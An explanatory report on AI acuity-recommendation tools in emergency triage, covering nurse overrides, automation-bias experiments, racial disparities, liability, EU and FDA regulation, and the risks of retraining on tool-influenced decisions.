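No published experiment seems to have given triage nurses deliberately wrong acuity levels. The closest is *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), an online study in which 59 registered nurses and nine physicians each read 21 short, fictional cases with a diagnosis and recommendation from an AI. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each one, rated how much they trusted it, and then learned whether it had been correct.

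| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations (680) | 568 (83.5%) | 112 (16.5%) |
| Wrong recommendations (748) | 374 (50%) | 374 (50%) |

Participants could partly tell good advice from bad. They trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of the wrong ones. The true share may be slightly higher, because the researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections.

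These results also show why an override rate is hard to interpret. Suppose nurses responded in the same way to a tool that is right 80% of the time. They would accept half of its wrong recommendations, which is 10% of all visits, and reject about a sixth of its correct ones, which is another 13%. They would override 23% of recommendations, and more than half of those overrides would replace a correct level. That override rate would make the nurses look independent-minded, even though they accepted half of the tool's errors.

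Real triage nurses could do better or worse than this. Choosing an acuity level is their job and primary care diagnosis isn't, so they should have a stronger opinion of their own at triage. They would also have a patient in front of them. But participants lost points for every mistake and got immediate feedback, which should have made them more careful, while a triage nurse may never find out what happened to a patient.

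The AI in this study was also wrong more than half the time, and a hospital probably wouldn't keep such a tool. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), an experiment on time-critical medical decisions, made only three of 12 recommendations wrong, because its designers worried that more errors would make participants distrust the system. If people become less watchful when errors are rare, they could accept a higher share of a good triage tool's mistakes. Choudhury and colleagues recruited participants through a paid survey panel and didn't verify that they were nurses or physicians, which is another reason to treat the 50% as a rough figure.

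The main weakness is that nobody in the study worked without the AI. Some participants who accepted a wrong diagnosis might have reached it alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* shows how much this can matter. Physicians saw simulated patients either with an AI's suggestions or with the suggestions hidden, and the researchers looked at the consultations in which the AI was wrong:

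| | AI was wrong | Physician made the same error |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown | 51 consultations | 29 (56.9%) |
| Suggestion hidden | 47 consultations | 19 (40.4%) |

Physicians often made the same error as an AI whose answer they hadn't seen, presumably because the case was misleading. The difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.09), and even if it is real, the advice caused only about three in ten of the matching errors in the first row. If a hospital counted every accepted mistake as automation bias, it would include many errors that nurses would have made without the software.

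An experiment on mammograms found a much larger effect. Its task was closer to triage in one way, since the radiologists had to choose a category on a numbered scale. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

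| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to the radiologists' accuracy when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the most experienced were correct more than twice as often as the least experienced. Even so, they misread more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. The study compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how well the radiologists would have read the same images alone.

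In the Shanghai survey, by contrast, attitudes and intentions didn't differ detectably by years of emergency experience. Both findings can be true, because experienced nurses may notice a tool's errors sooner than newer colleagues who like it equally well.

If triage nurses resemble the radiologists, hospitals that buy the software because they are short of experienced staff have a problem. A leader at Inspira Health, which uses KATE in all its emergency departments, told Becker's Hospital Review that Inspira no longer has "the luxury of having seasoned nurses in triage every day". Newer nurses probably benefit most from correct recommendations, but they may also be the least likely to catch wrong ones.

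### Whose level the nurse changes

Discretion lets a nurse respond to what the software can't measure, but it also allows bias to affect the decision. Sax and colleagues found a higher risk of under-triage among Black patients at Kaiser, though records alone aren't enough to prove that the nurses' judgment was the cause. Patients of different races may also differ in illness, access to other care, or what they tell the nurse.

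An experiment with actors removes most of these differences. For *Using Standardized Cases to Investigate Emergency Department Triage Disparities* (2026), researchers filmed three versions of each of four triage cases, with a White, a Black or a Hispanic actor as the patient, and took the correct levels from the ESI handbook. They randomly assigned 191 emergency nurses to see one version of each case. Nurses under-triaged 18% of the White patients, 22% of the Black patients and 24% of the Hispanic patients.

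The evidence for bias in these figures is weak. The raw differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.48). After adjustment, the odds of under-triage were 1.68 times as high for Hispanic patients as for White patients, but the margin of error ran from 1.002 to 2.82, which barely excludes equal odds. Only 24% of the invited nurses took part.

In the same experiment, nurses also thought 49% of the White patients and 48% of the Black patients were very likely to be admitted, compared with 37% of the Hispanic patients. This result may matter more for e-triage because, according to Henry, nurses at Johns Hopkins now judge acuity by the likelihood of admission. If they shared this tendency, they would be more likely to lower a recommended acuity level, or to accept one that was too low, when the patient was Hispanic.

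Nurses who always followed the software could still treat patients unequally, because a model can learn bias from its data. E-triage predicts hospitalization, and hospitals may not admit equally sick people equally often. *Deciphering the influence of demographic factors on the treatment of pediatric patients* (2025), a study of 339,400 emergency visits, found that at the same ESI level, Hispanic and Black children were less likely to be admitted. Differences in illness could explain some of that gap, since patients at the same level aren't all equally sick.

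Suppose two groups of patients are equally sick, but the hospital has admitted 26% of one group and 21% of the other. A model that predicts both admission rates perfectly would put the first group at level 3 and the second at level 4 under the hypothetical 25% cut-off used earlier. Checking the model's accuracy in each group wouldn't reveal the problem, because it predicts both rates correctly.

Leaving race out of the inputs doesn't solve this. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) notes that past emergency visits, insurance and access to primary care can help predict a patient's outcome but also reflect unequal access to care. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) includes how a patient arrived among such variables. E-triage uses this too, along with active medical problems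 from the record. Someone who has rarely been able to see a doctor may have undiagnosed diabetes and an empty problem list, so their chest pain would produce a lower predicted risk than the same pain in a patient whose diabetes is on record. A nurse who asks about thirst and weight loss could correct this with an upward override.

KATE could inherit bias more directly, because the acuity levels it was trained on came mostly from nurses, and clinicians reviewed only records in which the model's level differed from the nurse's. If nurses had consistently rated one group too low and the model had learned to do the same, their levels would have matched, and clinicians would not have reviewed those records.

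To settle this, a hospital would need to compare what happened to patients in each group after nurses moved them up, moved them down or accepted the recommended level. Comparing override rates isn't enough, because if the tool rates one group too low, fair nurses should move those patients up more often. Equal rates would then mean that nurses were leaving the tool's errors in place. Admission would be a poor measure of outcome, since it may carry the same bias. Deaths and emergency interventions would be better, though it might take years to record enough of them in the smaller groups.

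## Rules, liability and feedback around an override

A triage nurse may have to answer for a patient's acuity level whether the nurse chose it or accepted it from a tool. Fear of blame and a hospital's promise not to punish nurses can therefore both affect which recommendations they override.

### The promise at UMass Memorial

UMass Memorial Health began piloting KATE at two campuses in February 2023 and later extended it to all seven of its emergency departments. Experienced nurses worried about the software's mistakes and their own liability, according to TechTarget. The Worcester Business Journal reports that they also feared the hospital would use KATE to penalize nurses who made mistakes.

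Managers at UMass Memorial brought in union representatives early, as Becker's Hospital Review's *Facing ED headwinds, UMass Memorial found relief in triage overhaul* describes. The managers assured nurses and the Massachusetts Nurses Association that nurses would have the final say and wouldn't get into trouble for overriding KATE. The assurance matters because KATE compares the acuity level each nurse assigns with its own, so a hospital could easily list the nurses who disagree with it most.

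These accounts rely on Ken Shanahan, the manager who introduced the tool, so they are better evidence of what managers promised than of whether nurses believed it. The promise also covers only what the employer does, so a patient could still sue and a state nursing board could still investigate.

In a 2024 survey of 2,300 members of National Nurses United, a US union, 29% of respondents said they couldn't override AI with their own clinical judgment, according to Healthcare Brew. The survey covered AI in nursing generally, and a union's members may not be typical of all nurses.

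Beckman Coulter also leaves the final decision to the nurse. Its white paper, *TriageGO System Helps Johns Hopkins ED*, states that the tool recommends acuity levels but the examining nurse must assign them. In effect, this makes the nurse responsible for every level, including those the nurse only accepted. UMass gave its nurses the same authority but also protected them from discipline, which a software maker can't do for a hospital's employees.

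### Blame after an override and after an acceptance

Suppose a tool recommends level 2, the nurse changes it to 3, and the patient gets worse in the waiting room. The record shows that the nurse overrode a recommendation for more urgent care. If the tool had recommended 3 and the nurse had accepted it, the harm would have been the same, but the nurse could point out that the hospital's software had recommended that level.

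If managers and courts are more lenient about a triage error when the nurse followed the tool than when the nurse overrode it, nurses have a reason to accept recommendations they think are wrong. If managers and courts hold the nurse equally responsible in both cases, accepting the recommendation offers no protection, and the safest choice for the nurse is whichever level is more urgent, the tool's or their own.

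If nurses always chose the more urgent level when they and the tool disagreed, the high-acuity group could fill quickly. Suppose the tool and the nurses would each put 250 of 1,000 patients at level 1 or 2, with 180 patients in both groups. Nurses would then put 320 patients at those levels, 28% more than either would alone. Some of the extra 70 might need urgent care, but all of them would compete with the sickest patients for rooms.

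A promise like the one at UMass should reduce the first kind of pressure, but it would do less about the second unless it also covered nurses who accept a recommendation that turns out to be wrong.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act classifies emergency patient triage systems as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give the example of software that prioritizes patients in an emergency department without making a clinical assessment. Such software remains high-risk even if a nurse can override it, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains. Human oversight is one of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

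*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. According to VDE, a German technology association, staff must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it, and oversight must also address automation bias. An override button alone probably wouldn't satisfy this duty if nurses had no time to question the recommendation. Limiting overrides to one acuity level could also be a problem, because nurses couldn't fully reverse the tool's largest errors.

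These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to the following dates:

| Type of system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk because the Act lists its use, such as emergency triage (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk because it is, or is part of, a regulated product such as a medical device (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission's draft puts triage tools that aren't medical devices in the first row. A tool that is a medical device goes in the second if the device rules require an outside body to assess it. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) argues that both sets of rules apply to such a device. The draft is less clear, since it also describes the listed-use route as the one to follow when the product route doesn't apply. A cautious maker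 would therefore prepare for the earlier date.

The rules for devices may change again before then. The July regulation lets the Commission limit some of the Act's requirements, including human oversight, where device law protects patients equally well. A separate proposal would move the AI requirements for medical devices into device law, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*.

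Tools on the market before the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If retraining a model counted as a significant change, makers of older tools would have a reason not to retrain them, even when the reasons nurses gave for overriding a tool had revealed a fault.

Hospitals that use AI already have a weaker duty to take measures to help their staff understand it, but they don't have to guarantee that any nurse reaches a particular level of understanding. For triage, these measures could include teaching nurses which information the tool uses and which outcomes it predicts.

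### What US guidance asks

US law exempts some clinical decision support software from regulation as a medical device. The latest official interpretation is the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance of January 29, 2026, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). It made a minor correction to a version issued on January 6, which had replaced the 2022 guidance, as the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes. Software must meet four criteria to be exempt:

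1. It doesn't analyze medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or monitoring equipment.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information.
3. It supports a professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment without directing them.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

E-triage's use of vital signs probably doesn't violate the first criterion, because the FDA doesn't generally treat routine measurements from a single visit as a pattern. The third criterion is harder to meet because the tool recommends one level instead of a list of options. The FDA tolerates a single recommendation only when just one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria.

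The fourth criterion is the biggest obstacle. The FDA considers software for critical, time-sensitive decisions unable to meet it, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the reasons for the recommendation. Many patients at triage aren't in danger, but the tool also has to work for those who are. A nurse with only a few minutes for each patient is unlikely to have time for that review, even if the screen includes a short explanation.

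None of the FDA's examples is a tool that recommends an acuity level, but several are close. Software that alerts a professional to possible sepsis or stroke is a device, and so is software that decides whether a stroke patient should be transferred to a major center. KATE's sepsis detection, which UMass also uses, appears to fit the first example. The exemption covers software that supports prevention, diagnosis or treatment, so a maker who argued that an acuity level only determines a patient's place in line would need a different exemption.

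Under the FDA's reasoning, acuity tools are probably medical devices, but its guidance isn't binding and doesn't give nurses a right to override them. EU regulation requires that people be able to override a regulated tool, whereas in the US a tool can avoid regulation only if, among other conditions, professionals can judge independently of it. Neither approach settles who pays if a patient is harmed after an override.

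### What developers can learn from override reasons

Beckman Coulter's white paper states that nurses' reasons for disagreeing help improve TriageGO's predictions, but it doesn't explain how. The reasons can't all be used in the same way. Suppose four nurses change a recommended level from 3 to 2 and give these reasons:

- **The patient looks grey.** The tool has no input for appearance, so developers would have to add one.
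- **The patient is having chemotherapy, which isn't in the record.** The hospital needs to fix the record, and the model may be fine.
- **The patient has severe pain.** This can justify level 2 under ESI, but a risk-based tool may still have predicted the patient's outcome correctly.
- **A 4% risk is too high for level 3.** The nurse accepts the forecast but wants a different cut-off.

If developers treated all four as prediction errors, they could make a good forecast worse. The reasons also come only from visits where a nurse noticed a problem and described it, so they don't cover cases where a nurse accepted a wrong level.

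### Retraining on levels the tool influenced

A developer could skip the written reasons and retrain the model on the final levels nurses recorded. This would usually raise the agreement rate, because the new model would learn to recommend the level nurses most often entered for each kind of patient. But the nurses saw the old model's recommendations before recording those levels, so the new training data can include its mistakes.

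Suppose 200 patients all need level 2. For the 100 with chest pain, the tool recommends level 3, while nurses without the tool would choose level 2 for 70 and level 3 for the other 30. For the 100 with dizziness, the tool recommends level 4, while nurses without the tool would choose level 3 for all of them. When nurses disagree with the tool, they switch to its level 40% of the time.

With chest pain, 28 of the 70 nurses who were initially correct switch to level 3, so 58 patients end up at level 3 and 42 at level 2. A model retrained on these final levels would keep recommending 3, although most nurses would have been right without the tool. With dizziness, 40 patients end up at level 4 and 60 at level 3, so the retrained model would recommend 3, which is also wrong.

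| What the tool learned from | Chest pain | Dizziness | Agreement | Final level right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tool | 3 | 4 | 49% | 21% |
| Final levels, with the tool in use | 3 | 3 | 79% | 21% |
| Levels nurses chose without the tool | 2 | 3 | 91% | 41% |
| What the patients needed | 2 | 2 | 61% | 61% |

Retraining on final levels raises agreement by 30 percentage points without correcting any patient's level. The best tool in the table has a lower agreement rate than either tool trained on nurses' decisions.

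This risk is greater for KATE, whose original training data were mostly nurses' ESI levels. Its developers could reduce the risk by training on the level each nurse entered before seeing KATE's. But those levels would gradually become less independent of KATE as nurses learned what it tends to recommend.

E-triage learns from patient outcomes, so a wrong level that a nurse accepts isn't automatically treated as correct when the model is retrained. But the level can still change the outcome. Suppose 8% of a certain group of patients need critical care if they wait, but only 4% do if they are seen quickly. A model trained on data from when they waited would put them at level 2 under the invented 5% cut-off used earlier. They would then be seen quickly, and a model retrained on the new outcomes would estimate their risk at 4% and move them down to level 3. Because the level 2 recommendation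 had worked, they would be made to wait again, and their risk would return to 8%.

Hospital admission can cause the opposite problem. A low acuity level can make a patient less likely to be admitted, and the lack of admission then seems to confirm that the patient was low-risk. Developers can check for both effects by recording each patient's level and waiting time, then comparing similar patients who got different levels. Hiding the recommendation at a random sample of visits would help more.

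### Agreement rates as a performance measure

Beckman Coulter advises hospitals to share agreement rates with managers. Managers can use these rates to find differences worth investigating. If most nurses on a shift agree with the tool about 85% of the time and one agrees only 60% of the time on similar patients, that nurse may be using old rules, entering complaints incorrectly, or catching mistakes by the tool that the others miss.

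A figure reported as "accuracy" may measure only how often nurses agree with the model. Shanahan told TechTarget that the accuracy of ESI levels at UMass rose from about 55% to 65–70% with KATE, but it's unclear from the article who decided which levels were correct. If KATE did, the figure would rise whenever nurses followed KATE more often.

Before adopting KATE, Inspira Health measured under-triage at 23.2% of all visits and 51.1% of high-risk presentations, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The first figure is about seven times Kaiser's 3.3%. A difference that large suggests that the two organizations judged under-triage by different standards, though Inspira's nurses may have been less accurate.

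The Emergency Nurses Association (ENA, 2023) describes a study of triage accuracy as a possible quality indicator. The researchers, one of whom worked for Mednition, ran more than 9,600 heart attack and heart failure records through KATE. If a hospital grades nurses against the acuity levels a tool assigns, it counts every correct override as an error.

Even with an honest label, the measure can push nurses to comply. Suppose a department starts giving managers each nurse's agreement rate, and overall agreement rises from 80% to 90%. If it records each nurse's first level before showing the recommendation, it can see where the rise came from:

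| Invented example | First level matched | Switched when it differed | Final agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before managers saw the rates | 75% | 20% | 80% |
| Afterward, if nurses' own assessments changed | 87.5% | 20% | 90% |
| Afterward, if nurses deferred more | 75% | 60% | 90% |

The last row is a warning sign, although nurses might be deferring more because they have learned that the tool is usually right. The second row may reflect better triage, but nurses under pressure could also learn to guess the tool's recommendation and enter it first. To tell improvement from compliance, the department also needs to know whether the acuity levels were right.

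A feedback system would need to save the nurse's first acuity level, the recommended level, the final level, any reason for overriding, and the software version for every visit. It should also log changes to the complaint or vital signs made after the recommendation appeared, because a nurse could avoid an override by editing an entry until the tool gave the desired level. Recording later changes to a waiting patient's level, deaths, and emergency interventions would also help. Reviewers who can't see the tool's level could then judge a random sample of both accepted and overridden recommendations.

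Reviewers should find fewer wrong final acuity levels if nurses are improving. If nurses are merely complying, agreement with the recommendations will rise, and reviewers will find more cases where a nurse first disagreed with a wrong recommendation and then accepted it.
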